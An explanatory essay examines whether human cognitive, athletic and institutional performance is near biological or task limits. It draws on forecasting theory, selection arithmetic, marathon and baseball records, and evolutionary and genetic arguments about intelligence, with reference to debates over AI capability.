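# Whether human cognitive and institutional performance is near a natural ceiling

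## What it means to be near a ceiling, and how one could tell

Human performance is near a natural ceiling if people, and the organisations they form, could not become much better at what they do, whether that is running, calculating, forecasting, managing a factory or choosing a government. Sports scientists ask whether this is true of world records, economists ask it about firms and psychologists about expertise. The question has also divided writers on artificial intelligence, because a machine can beat people by a wide margin only at tasks where human performance is far below what is possible. The best performers in a field may be close to the best possible, or they may only be the best that limited selection, training and competition have produced so far, and the two cases can look alike to an observer.

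Much of the disagreement comes from the word "ceiling", which can mean three things. The current best is the highest performance that any person or organisation has yet achieved at a task. The biological limit is the highest performance a human body or brain could reach with ideal selection and training. The task limit is the highest performance that anything at all could reach, and physics, mathematics or chance sets it. Headroom is the distance between the current best and one of the two limits, so a claim about headroom means little until it names the limit. (An organisation has no body. For a firm or a weather service the useful comparison is usually with the task limit, or with a better-run organisation of the same kind.)

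Multiplying large numbers in the head shows how far apart the biological limit and the task limit can be. Competitive mental calculators practise for years and still need many seconds to multiply two eight-digit numbers. Nobody has shown that they are within a few per cent of the fastest any brain could manage, but if they are, they are almost at the biological limit for speed and still very far from the task limit, since a pocket calculator gives the answer almost instantly. Yudkowsky (2013) uses the same comparison in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, noting that the brain performs, on a crude estimate, some 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second but applies hardly any of that power to the multiplication. The task limit also depends on what is measured. If only accuracy is scored, the same competitors are at the limit, because nothing can do better than getting every digit right.

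### Error that no skill removes

In some tasks chance sets the limit. Irreducible error is the error that remains however good the predictor is, because the outcome is partly random or chaotic. A small calculation makes the idea exact. Let an event have probability p, given everything a forecaster could possibly know, and let the forecaster state the probability q. Score the forecast by the squared difference between q and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected score is

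(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Skill can reduce the first term to zero by making q equal to p, but it cannot reduce the second. The second term is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a 90 per cent chance. No person, group or computer can average less than 0.25 on the coin without information about how it will land.

Nobody observes p, so a forecaster's score alone does not show how close the forecaster is to the floor. An average score of 0.15 could mean that the floor is 0.15, or that the floor is 0.05 and the forecaster's own errors add the other 0.10. What a forecaster could know also changes over time. A new satellite or a better survey lets skilled forecasters remove some error that was previously irreducible.

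### Where people are thought to stand

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people are already near the task limit in some important areas. One of the essay's headings is "Human ability is not constrained by biology". In their view, power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, matters rather than intelligence. Human bodies and brains have changed little since ancestral times while human power has grown enormously, so they reason that the growth must have come from knowledge and tools. They consider a machine another tool, so they think it is fair to compare it only with people who use it, and they see no useful sense in which the machine is more intelligent than those people.

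They grant that chess is an exception. Machines play it far better than people, and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. They attribute this to speed, but say that speed matters in few real tasks and that where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. In many other areas they expect irreducible error to be high and believe that "human performance is essentially near that limit".

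Narayanan and Kapoor draw two predictions from this. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The self-interest condition matters because experiments that ask subjects only whether they believe a claim, or whether they will give up a £20 bonus to charity, do not test it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says the very best human forecasters are still ahead of the best AI systems but expects parity within about six months.

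The two authors admit that their predictions are not yet precise, because it is unclear how much slack to allow for human failings such as limited patience or poor calibration (stating 90 per cent for things that happen 70 per cent of the time). This is a significant concession, because poor calibration belongs to the first term of the formula above, the part that skill can remove. A forecaster who needs the allowance is therefore not at the task limit. The appeal to speed is also open to doubt, since predicting the folded shape of a protein doesn't require quick reflexes, and machines became far better than people at that too. And if the unit of comparison is always a person plus the latest tool, every improvement in the tool counts as an improvement in the person. That may be the right way to think about power, but it doesn't address the biological limit.

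*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply published the same year by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that there is no prior reason to put the limit on how efficiently a learner can use data at the human level, and that people themselves differ by orders of magnitude. It also defends comparing intelligence across species, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider ill-defined. Size is ill-defined too, it argues, since a forty-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a man by one measure and smaller by another. Yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, and Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew. This is a good enough answer to the objection that such comparisons are incoherent. It is a weaker answer to the problem of irreducible error, which depends on the task and not on the mind, since even a vastly superior mind would predict coin tosses no better than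 a human with the same information.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). He says humans filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were well adapted to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the same view in an interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He says human intelligence is special mainly as "the least possible level of intelligence that suffices to construct a computer". If less intelligence had been enough to build one, he argues, people would be having the conversation at that lower level.

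*How intelligent are we?*, a post on the blog Technically Exists, argues from timing that humans should be near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation. The step from chimpanzee brains to human brains took about 5 million years. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, and everything since has happened too fast for evolution to make more than small changes. A species that becomes able to build a civilisation will therefore do so, and start wondering about its own intelligence, before its brain has changed much further.

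The archaeological record doesn't fit this argument perfectly. People lived in the Fertile Crescent for some 40,000 years before anyone there farmed, and then populations with no contact took up farming independently, several of them within a few thousand years of one another. This suggests that something other than intelligence, perhaps the climate, had delayed farming. If so, humans had passed the minimum intelligence some time before. But 40,000 years is short next to 5 million, so the argument still holds in a slightly looser form. A more serious gap is that it locates only the minimum. It seems unlikely that the least intelligence sufficient for civilisation is also the most that physics allows, but we can't infer from the timing how far apart the two are.

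Yudkowsky extends the pessimism to institutions. John von Neumann, among the most gifted mathematicians of the last century, had a brain not visibly much larger than anyone else's. Yudkowsky argues that the world's brains ought therefore to be capable of at least what seven billion telepathic von Neumanns could do, and that civilisation plainly falls short of this. People exchange ideas through the narrow channel of speech, each generation spends years relearning what the last one knew, and funding bodies discard useful work or steer able people towards less important problems. He does not try to measure how much each of these holds civilisation back, and he says the sociology of science is not really his field.

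These positions conflict less than their proponents' tone suggests. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss how good a mind could be, while Narayanan and Kapoor discuss how much a better mind could gain at particular tasks. If elections are mostly noise, humans might forecast them about as well as anything can, even if we are barely able to run a civilisation. The two sides disagree about how many important tasks are like chess, where a better mind can outperform humans, and how many are like predicting a coin toss, where it can't.

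A third, more modest view is that most fields have never selected or trained people hard enough for anyone to know whether performance is near a ceiling. This view predicts that people still have room to improve before they reach the biological limit, but it does not address the task limit. Some arithmetic supports it, which is not true of the other two positions.

### The arithmetic of selection

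Suppose that ability at some task follows a bell curve. About two thirds of people are then within one standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, of the average. There is no exact general formula for the expected ability of the best of N people drawn at random, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to find it, and the good ones give nearly the same answer.

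| People in the pool | Expected best, in SD above average | Gain over a pool a hundred times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.3 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 100 million | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 0.7 |

*Extreme Value Theory 3* gives a rule for large N that a reader can use to check the figures. The estimate is the level that one person in N exceeds, plus 0.577 of the gap between that level and the higher one that one person in 2.718 × N exceeds. For a million people, the levels are 4.75 and 4.95, so the estimate is 4.87, which is 0.01 off the exact value.

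Each hundredfold increase in the number of people searched raises the expected best by less, because the bell curve thins out faster and faster. About one person in 32,000 is more than 4 SD above average, one in 3.5 million more than 5, and one in a billion more than 6. Going from 4 to 5 SD therefore means searching about 110 times as many people, and going from 5 to 6 nearly 300 times as many. A rough upper bound on the expected best of N people is √(2 ln N) SD above average, so doubling that bound means raising N to the fourth power, for example from ten thousand people to ten thousand trillion.

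A neglected field could improve a lot by drawing on more people. If 10,000 people seriously attempt something that 100 million might have attempted, and the 10,000 are no more gifted than the rest, then having all 100 million try should raise the best performer's ability by nearly 2 SD, or about 28 points on the scale of an IQ test. A field that already draws on 100 million people has much less to gain. Another hundredfold increase would add only 0.7 SD, and it would take 10 billion people, more than are now alive. Even a field that had drawn on everyone alive could still be short of the biological limit, which depends on the best possible human rather than the best one now living.

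Among other simplifications, the calculation assumes a bell curve. Real distributions can have fat tails, meaning more extreme cases than the curve predicts. Men's heights follow the curve closely for most of its range, with an average around 1.75 metres and an SD of about 7 centimetres, so the tallest of 100 million men should be about 2.15 metres tall. Robert Wadlow, whose pituitary gland never stopped producing growth hormone, reached 2.72 metres. If some talents have similar outliers, the table understates what a wider search could find.

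The expected-maximum calculation also omits training and new methods. A coaching method that lifts every competitor by one SD raises the top mark as much as expanding the pool from 10,000 people to a million, and usually costs less. New methods can change how much a given ability is worth. The person who is best on one trait is also usually not the best on another, even when the traits are correlated. As the pool size N grows, the chance that the same person ranks first on both falls towards one in N. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the example of basketball, where the tallest player is not the best player. A field that selects people by examination may therefore search millions and still miss the person who would have been best at the work.

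### Five tests

Nobody can observe a performance ceiling directly, so it has to be inferred. Five kinds of evidence recur, though each can be misleading: records that flatten, a shrinking spread among the best performers, what happens when the talent pool grows, comparison with a machine or a mathematically proven limit, and whether people improve after seeing something better.

Records would flatten even without a ceiling. If each year's best result were an independent draw from a distribution that never changed, the chance of a new record in year n would be 1/n, and a century would produce about five records, most of them early. Plateaus also end when someone changes the method. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that electric dynamos did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. A plot of output in year thirty would have seemed to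 show a ceiling, but the gains came once factory owners rebuilt their floors around the production line.

The spread among top performers should narrow as they approach a limit, which is how the biologist Stephen Jay Gould interpreted the history of batting averages in baseball. But a larger pool of people also narrows the spread. On a bell curve, which has no upper limit, the expected gap between the best and the second best is about a quarter of a standard deviation among 10,000 people and about a sixth among 100 million. Imitation narrows the spread too. Forecasters who read one another, for example, will agree closely whether or not they are right.

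Growth in the talent pool comes closer to an experiment. If a field admits people it used to shut out and the best results then rise, the old champions were not at the biological limit. But the size of the pool is hard to estimate. In *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling*, Yan, Burgos and colleagues (2022) rank players by combining how far each stood above his contemporaries with an estimate of the size of the talent pool he came from. Ty Cobb had a higher batting average in 1911 than Tony Gwynn had in 1997, but Gwynn ranks as the more talented batter because he came from a larger pool. Most of the alternative assumptions the team tried gave the same answer. However, they assume that talent has the same distribution in every era and that the most talented people are in the major leagues, and they acknowledge that their ranking depends critically on the estimate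 of the pool.

A talent pool can also grow without producing much more, which is just as hard to interpret. Yudkowsky judges that real scientific progress has stayed roughly constant while the number of scientists has grown greatly. Perhaps the problems are getting harder, or each discovery has to wait for the one before it, in which case science is already moving about as fast as it can. Or perhaps old professors block new ideas and money goes to the wrong people. He leans towards the second explanation, though he admits he knows most fields only from a distance.

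If a machine beats every human at a task, the best human performance so far was below the task's limit. The result gives no information about humans' biological limit, and the machine may have won through speed at a version of the task that few people care about. If machines only match the best humans, the result is hard to interpret. Both may have reached the lowest possible error, or the machine may have learned from human examples and copied human mistakes. A theorem is stronger evidence because it can bound every possible method, but it holds only under its assumptions, which real markets and elections may not meet.

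The last test is the most informative about the biological limit. If people study a better performer and then do better unaided, they had room to improve all along and lacked the knowledge to do it. The improvement has to be unaided because someone who has memorised a machine's answers, or secretly consults it, will score higher without having gained any skill. Failure to improve proves less, because the better method may be beyond any human brain, or nobody may yet have found a way to explain it.

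## Sports records and the limits of the body

Sport provides better evidence about human limits than any other field. Officials have timed and measured many of the same events since the first modern Olympic Games in 1896, and physiologists know a good deal about what makes one runner faster than another. The limit in question is biological, so the fact that a motorcycle can cover a marathon course in well under an hour is not evidence that human runners could go faster.

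Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008), in *The Citius End*, made the best-known case that athletes are almost at their limit. They collected 3,263 world records from all 147 measurable Olympic events in track and field, swimming, cycling, speed skating and weightlifting, up to 2007. To each event they fitted curves of the form

record(t) = b + Δe<sup>−at</sup>

where b is the limit that the record approaches, Δ is the improvement over the period, a sets how sharply the curve bends, and t is time, scaled to run from 0 to 1. (For jumps and lifts Δ is negative, so the curve rises towards b.) On average the records started at 75 per cent of the fitted limits and had reached 99 per cent by 2007. A typical new record beat the old one by 2.4 per cent in the first 30 years and by 1.0 per cent in the last ten. From this the team forecast that half of all records would improve by no more than 0.05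 per cent by 2027. In a marathon, 0.05 per cent is about four seconds.

The margin of error on each limit averaged plus or minus 2.28 per cent, more than twice the estimated 1 per cent of headroom remaining. The estimated date of 2027 had a range of 2002 to 2120. An algorithm also splits each event's history wherever the slope changes and fits a new curve to each piece. The 147 events needed 363 pieces, so a new curve replaced one that had pointed to a different limit on some 216 occasions. The close fit to past records depends on these new curves, but the team assumes in its forecast that there will be no more of them. It states this assumption openly as "present conditions prevailing".

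Marck, Antero and colleagues argued in *Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?* (2017) that sports records, lifespan and height have all levelled off, and that modern societies have therefore brought the species to its limits. The best annual performances in the 800 metres, high jump and shot put have been roughly flat since 1980. Nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122, and average height has stopped rising in the tallest populations of Europe and North America. But average height depends on childhood nutrition, so a plateau in rich countries may only mean that nearly all children there now eat enough.

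Marck and colleagues also describe some recent gains from technology as artificial and say that these do not affect the idea of a biological limit. Yet they credit technology, nutrition and medicine with much of the earlier rise. It's hard to see why such gains should count while the curve is climbing but not once it is flat.

### Horses, dogs and sprinters

In *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans* (2008), the Stanford biologist Mark Denny compared human runners with racing animals to examine whether population growth explained why runners kept getting faster. He applied three statistical models to the top speeds of greyhounds, thoroughbreds and elite athletes. Kentucky Derby winners had not become faster since the 1940s, and greyhound speeds had levelled off in the 1970s, although breeders were producing more animals than before. Men were still improving at every distance.

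*100 m World record could go as low as 9.48 s*, a summary in the journal that published the study, gives Denny's limits for people as 9.48 seconds for the men's 100 metres and, after a correction, 10.39 seconds for the women's. He expected the men's marathon record, then Haile Gebrselassie's 2:03:59, to fall by between 2 minutes 7 seconds and 4 minutes 23 seconds, to a limit between 2:01:52 and 1:59:36. He thought Paula Radcliffe's 2:15:25 was already very close to the women's limit, and suggested that female marathon runners might be the first to test his predictions.

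Horses are probably the best evidence in sport for a biological ceiling, because breeders select them for speed, which nobody has done with humans, and have strong financial reasons to keep trying. But the ceiling may apply only to the breed, not to the species. According to Quartz's *Kentucky Derby*, 95 per cent of thoroughbreds descend from a single Arabian horse, and Denny himself wrote that breeding from different stock might produce faster animals.

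### Joyner's ideal runner

Fitted curves contain no biology. Michael Joyner, a physician and researcher at the Mayo Clinic, tried a different approach. Joyner (1991), in *Modeling*, calculated how fast a man could run a marathon if he combined the best values that laboratories had measured in elite runners. The calculation uses three quantities:

- Maximal oxygen uptake (VO₂max) is the most oxygen a runner can use, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. It caps the energy available from aerobic metabolism.
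- The lactate threshold is the share of that maximum at which lactate starts to build up in the blood. Runners can sustain roughly this effort for a marathon.
- Running economy is the speed a runner gets from a given oxygen uptake.

Multiplying the three together gives marathon speed. Joyner took a VO₂max of 84, near the top of the range in a study of 19 elite runners, and a lactate threshold of 85 per cent, which leaves a sustainable uptake of 71.4. For economy he used the two most efficient of 12 runners whom other researchers had tested on a treadmill. The line through their results was

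speed in km/h = 0.2936 × oxygen uptake + 2.6481,

which gives 23.6 km/h, or a marathon in 1:47:13. Joyner considered this unrealistic. A treadmill runner meets no air resistance, which costs 7 to 8 per cent outdoors, and oxygen use drifts upwards by enough over two hours to cost another 2 to 3 per cent. He therefore slowed the runner by 10 per cent and arrived at 1:57:58, almost nine minutes faster than the record at the time, 2:06:50. Average values for all three quantities gave only 2:24:10.

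Joyner doubted that any runner would ever have all three values. If each occurs in one person in a thousand and they are independent, only one person in a billion has all of them. They may not be independent, because elite runners at shorter distances had a higher VO₂max than elite marathoners but needed more oxygen to run at the same speed. The data on running economy stopped at 17.7 km/h, so he had to extrapolate to much faster speeds. He concluded that either the record could fall a long way or physiologists did not understand what limits runners.

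Joyner's estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. He mentions anecdotal reports of runners who could sustain 90 per cent of their maximum, and using that figure in his equation instead of 85 per cent lowers the time to about 1:52. His 1:57:58 is best read as an estimate based on the measurements available in 1990, and better measurements could change it by several minutes.

### London, April 2026

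On 26 April 2026, Sabastian Sawe of Kenya won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, the first time anyone had broken two hours in a race that counts for records. World Athletics confirmed the record in July (*Ratified*, 2026). Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia finished in 1:59:41 and Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in 2:00:28, so all three men beat the old record of 2:00:35, which Kelvin Kiptum set in 2023.

Two other curve-fitting forecasts set limits for the men's marathon. Liu and Schutz estimated in 1998 that the record would never go below 2:00:43, according to Marathon Handbook's *Countdown To The First Sub-2:00:00*. Simon Angus of Monash Business School put the limit at 1:58:05, Medical Xpress' *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032* (2019) reported.

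| Forecast | Event | Predicted limit | Record | Has the limit held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyner, 1991 | Men's marathon | 1:57:58 | 1:59:30 | Yes |
| Liu and Schutz, 1998 | Men's marathon | 2:00:43 | 1:59:30 | No |
| Denny, 2008 | Men's marathon | 2:01:52 to 1:59:36 | 1:59:30 | No |
| Denny, 2008 | Men's 100 m | 9.48 s | 9.58 s | Yes |
| Denny, 2008 | Women's 100 m | 10.39 s | 10.49 s | Yes |
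| Angus, 2019 | Men's marathon | 1:58:05 | 1:59:30 | Yes |

Denny's sprint limits have held, but Sawe ran the marathon six seconds faster than the fast end of Denny's range. Denny's limit for female marathoners was off by more. Tigst Assefa ran 2:11:53 in Berlin in 2023, over three minutes faster than the time Denny had thought close to the limit.

The forecast for 2027 by Berthelot and colleagues covers 125 events, so a handful of them cannot confirm or refute it. The men's high jump and long jump records have stood since the early 1990s, as the team would have expected. But since 2007 the men's 100 metres record has fallen from 9.74 to 9.58 seconds (1.6 per cent), the men's pole vault record has risen from 6.14 to 6.31 metres (2.8 per cent), and the men's marathon record has fallen from 2:04:26 by 4.0 per cent. If the marathon had only the average 1 per cent of room for improvement in 2007,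 its limit was about 2:03:11. Allowing for the average margin of error lowers that limit to 2:00:23, which is still slower than the current record.

Forecasters who predicted when somebody would break two hours did somewhat better. Angus at first expected it in May 2032. In Monash Lens' *Kenya’s Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier* he says that after Kiptum's record he had moved the date to March 2027, eleven months later than it happened. Joyner and two colleagues had estimated in 2011 that it would come between 2025 and the late 2030s, as he recalls in The Week's *How low can marathon times go?*

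### Where the minutes came from

Most of the track and field records standing in 2011 dated from 1993 or earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Have track and field performances peaked?* (2011) suggested that this plateau would last only until the next breakthrough in training, technique or something else. In the marathon, the plateau did end, possibly because of a new shoe.

The Nike Vaporfly, which has a stiff sole and unusually springy foam, cuts the energy needed to run at a given speed by about 4 per cent, according to Conway (2021) in a student journal. In Joyner's equation, that saving lowers the ideal runner's time from 1:57:58 to about 1:53:45. If Sawe's shoes gave him the same proportional benefit, he would have run about 2:04 in the shoes of the 1990s, close to the 2007 record. This estimate is rough because runners differ in how much they gain from such shoes, newer models may be better,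 and a saving measured on a treadmill produces a smaller gain in speed outdoors, where air resistance increases with speed.

A comparison with track running also points to something specific to long road races. Joyner notes in The Week that many elite runners have marathon times 4.6 or 4.7 times their best for 10,000 metres. Joshua Cheptegei took less than seven seconds off the 10,000 metres record in 2020, bringing it to 26:11, and the lower ratio would give a marathon time of 2:00:27. Sawe was almost a minute faster. Emig and Adam (2024), in *Evolution of world running record performances for men and women*, likewise attribute recent records to better endurance, presumably with help from technology. Shoes could account for the discrepancy, because the rules allow much thicker soles on the road than on the track, but so could fuelling and pacing.

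Joyner suspected that his ideal runner might run out of the carbohydrate stored in his muscles before the finish. Marathoners now take in more carbohydrate during a race than they did in 1991, which should ease that constraint, though the number of minutes this saves is much less certain than the number saved by the shoes.

Good pacing saves energy too, and running behind others recovers part of the 7 to 8 per cent that Joyner deducted for air resistance. In an exhibition in Italy in 2017, Eliud Kipchoge ran 2:00:25 when the official record was 2:02:57. He had a favourable course, teams of pacemakers and new shoes, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the two-and-a-half-minute difference. Record rules forbid fresh pacemakers from joining partway through a race, but Sawe ran with rivals until the last mile.

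The contribution of a wider talent pool is harder to estimate. The arithmetic of selection suggests that searching more people raises the expected best slowly, so a wider pool probably doesn't explain a sudden improvement. Two other men also beat the old record on the same morning, which suggests a shared cause, such as equipment, weather or the competition between the three, rather than one extraordinary talent. But each of the three men comes from a different country, and a large pool helps produce a field this deep.

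Doping also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Marck and colleagues think drugs contributed to the last burst of records, in the 1980s and 1990s. If so, clean athletes could have improved for decades without matching those records, which would then show a plateau despite the improvement. In *Speed Trends in Male Distance Running*, Kruse, Carter and colleagues (2014) examined the 40 fastest performances of each year from 1980 to 2013. Times improved through the 1990s and into the mid-2000s, but 5,000-metre times improved little after that. This slowdown is consistent with better drug testing, but also with a biological limit.

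Doping makes recent fast times hard to interpret. Ruth Chepngetich ran a marathon in 2:09:56 in 2024 and received a three-year doping ban in 2025 after a later test, which makes her time poor evidence of what women can do without drugs. A negative test at a race does not rule out earlier drug use, so nobody can say how much of the recent improvement happened without drugs.

### The disappearance of the .400 hitter

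Baseball offers a different kind of evidence, since a batter's success depends on how good the pitchers are. A batting average is hits divided by official attempts, and .400 over a season is exceptional. In nine of the thirty seasons from 1901 to 1930, at least one major league player reached it. Nobody in the major leagues has done it since Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941.

Many fans concluded that batters had become worse. Gould argued the reverse in magazine essays during the 1980s and at greater length in his book *Full House* (1996). The average for regular players had barely changed, but the spread around it had shrunk:

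| Decade | Average | Standard deviation | Distance of .400 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | .266 | .0371 | 3.6 SD |
| 1940s | .267 | .0326 | 4.1 SD |
| 1970s | .261 | .0317 | 4.4 SD |

If batting averages followed a bell curve, about one player in 6,500 would have hit .400 in the 1910s and one in 170,000 in the 1970s. Relative to his contemporaries, George Brett's .390 in 1980 was about as exceptional as Ty Cobb's .420 in 1911. Gould attributed this to a limit on human ability, which he called the right wall. The best batters of 1911 were already near it, and everyone else has since moved closer. Pitchers improved at the same time, and officials changed the rules whenever pitchers or batters gained too much of an advantage, so the league batting average stayed where it was.

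The best objection is that selecting from more people would narrow the spread even if ability had no upper limit. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and the leagues take the best one in 100 of the people who want to play. If the pool grows until they take only the best one in 1,000, the spread of ability among players falls by about a sixth. In Gould's figures, the spread of batting averages fell by about a seventh between the 1910s and the 1970s, though the match is only approximate because luck accounts for some of the spread in any season. The leagues did draw on many more people over that period, especially after they began admitting Black players in 1947.

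Gould had other evidence that play had improved. Fielding averages, the share of chances that fielders handle without an error, rose for decades and then levelled off. But a fielding average can't exceed 1.000, so it would have to level off even if fielders kept getting faster and covering more ground. The figures therefore support Gould's claim that the typical player got better much more strongly than the claim that the best players were near a biological limit.

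### How much a flat curve can prove

Sports records rule out large improvements with existing methods. Liu and Schutz were wrong about the marathon by only 73 seconds in two hours, or 1 per cent. If a 90-minute marathon were possible, a curve fitted to a century of records would probably show it. Such a curve is much less useful for estimating the last few per cent of possible improvement, because the fitted limit changes as results are added. In a forecast that appears in Marathon Handbook, adding the results since 1998 lowered the range of possible marathon times by eight to ten minutes.

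A plateau is stronger evidence of a biological limit if results stop improving even though more people take part and training and equipment stay the same, and if physiology independently gives the same limit. The marathon appears to meet this last condition, since Joyner's 1:57:58 and Angus's 1:58:05 are only seven seconds apart. The physiologist Ed Coyle also named a limit of 1:58, according to The Science of Sport's *The limit of human performance* (2010). But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Joyner based his calculation on runners in the shoes of the 1970s and 1980s, while Angus's records by 2019 included a run in the new shoes. With a 4 per cent saving in energy, Joyner's runner would finish more than four minutes faster than Angus's limit.

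## The human brain: evolution, genes and the speed of thought

Joyner could estimate a limit for the marathon because physiologists know which measurable quantities determine a runner's speed. Nobody has a comparable formula for thinking, so psychologists rank people instead. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single number called the general factor, or g, summarises this overlap. IQ tests estimate g on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The question about the biological limit is whether anyone could be far more intelligent than the most intelligent people so far, and most of the evidence is indirect.

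### Why evolution has not supplied more

If greater intelligence were useful and had few biological drawbacks, natural selection should already have produced it. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) extend this reasoning to any proposed improvement to the human body or mind. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why, if the change is an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They think three kinds of answer can meet it.

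One answer is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns, which was hard to sustain when food was scarce. The birth canal, which has to stay narrow for upright walking, also limited the size of a baby's head. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have eased both constraints. If energy use rises in step with size, a brain 10 per cent larger would need only 2 per cent more food, or about half a banana a day. The demands on the brain have also changed. Hunter-gatherers seldom needed to count beyond five or ten, and someone absorbed in an abstract problem might not have noticed a predator.

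Another answer is that people value things that natural selection does not favour, such as contraception. Greater mathematical ability might improve someone's life but leave them with fewer children. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that anyone who gives this answer should be able to say roughly how the improvement would have reduced fertility or survival, and should otherwise suspect a side effect that nobody has noticed.

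The remaining answer is that evolution could not produce the improvement. Cells can't make silicon chips, for example. Evolution can also get stuck where every small change is harmful, even though a large one would help. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix. People might be healthier without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution can't remove it gradually.

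Evolution may also not have had enough time. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage in fitness needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. With a 10 per cent advantage, it needs only 92. About 480 generations have passed since farming began, so only mutations with an advantage of about 2 per cent or more could have spread that far since then. Bostrom and Sandberg describe the mutation as recessive, meaning it works only in people who inherit two copies, but their figures fit a mutation that works with a single copy. A recessive mutation would take roughly a thousand times longer.

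Given these answers, the argument for a nearby limit is much weaker than it first appears. It gives some reason to think that no small, simple change would have given our ancestors both more intelligence and more surviving children. The most intelligent possible human brain could still be far more intelligent than ours, because evolution would not have favored changes that raised intelligence without also increasing the number of surviving children.

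### What a better brain would cost

Some trade-offs in intelligence would remain even with unlimited food. One is how long to persist with a problem before trying another. Suppose t minutes of work on a problem yield 1 − e<sup>−t/10</sup> units of progress, so returns diminish, and switching to a new problem takes five minutes. Progress per minute is then highest at about 8.6 minutes per problem. It is 18 per cent lower at 20 minutes per problem and 24 per cent lower at three. A drug that improves concentration should therefore help people who switch too early and hinder those who already persist for about the right time.

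Some experiments with stimulants fit this pattern. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues found in 2009 that amphetamine helped low scorers on a word-association test and made high scorers do worse.

Improving one ability can also damage another. In 1999 Tang and colleagues engineered mice to make more of a receptor involved in memory. The mice learned faster, but in later experiments they reacted more strongly to lasting pain. The psychologist Alexander Luria described Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who had trouble recognising people because he noticed every change in their expressions.

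A larger brain needs disproportionately more wiring. In 2000, Zhang and Sejnowski compared mammals of very different sizes and found that white matter, the long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain, increases faster than grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, as brains get larger. By their formula, doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.35. Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain, and the thicker fibres that would speed them up take more space. The oldest known *Homo sapiens* skulls, from about 300,000 years ago, held brains of roughly modern size, as one would expect if the costs and benefits of growth had balanced by then.

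Evolution balances intelligence against everything else that affects survival, so the level it settles on is not the highest a brain could reach. If the chance of survival changes smoothly around that level, small departures from it make little difference, and a somewhat more intelligent brain might have reduced our ancestors' chances only slightly. Drugs and single-gene changes are also crude ways to alter a brain, so their side effects don't show that every way of raising intelligence would do similar harm.

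### Ten thousand small differences

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Hsu argues that the biological limit of human intelligence is far above the level anyone has ever reached. He estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount, and that their effects mostly add up. Nobody has inherited more than a modest surplus of the helpful variants. He calculates that someone who had them all might be about 100 standard deviations above average, whereas von Neumann was perhaps 6 above.

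Suppose each of 10,000 variants has a helpful and a harmful form, equally common, and each person gets one form of each variant at random. The number of helpful forms a person has is then like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, with an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation (SD) of 50. A person at +6 SD has 5,300 helpful forms, and a person with all 10,000 is at +100 SD. The probability that random mating would produce someone with all 10,000 is about one in 10<sup>3010</sup>.

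The figure of 100 depends on the two forms being equally common, which Hsu acknowledges is a simplification. In his own data, the harmful forms appear to be rarer, with typical frequencies of 10 to 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, the average person carries 1,000 harmful forms, the SD is 30, and a person with none is 33 SD above average. The count of 10,000 variants is also uncertain, because he estimated it from a genetic signal smaller than the statistical noise. With only 1,000 variants, the result falls to between 10 and 11 SD. These SDs measure genetic differences alone. If genes explain half the variation in IQ, 33 genetic SD correspond to about 23 SD of IQ. All of these figures are well above 6, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact inputs.

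This depends on the effects continuing to add up, and Hsu gives several reasons to think they do. Similarity in IQ rises roughly in proportion to shared genes: the correlation is 0.77 for identical twins raised apart, 0.47 for full siblings raised together and 0.05 for adopted siblings. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, so selection works mainly on variants that help on their own. If two harmful variants are rare, few people have both, so any interaction between them explains little of the differences between people.

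If interactions hardly matter among living people because the relevant combinations are rare, additivity could still fail in a genome with thousands of changes at once, and studies of living people can't show whether it would. A straight line can fit a curve very well over 6 SD and badly over 30. Skull size, energy supply and wiring might each cause diminishing returns long before anyone reached the end of Hsu's line.

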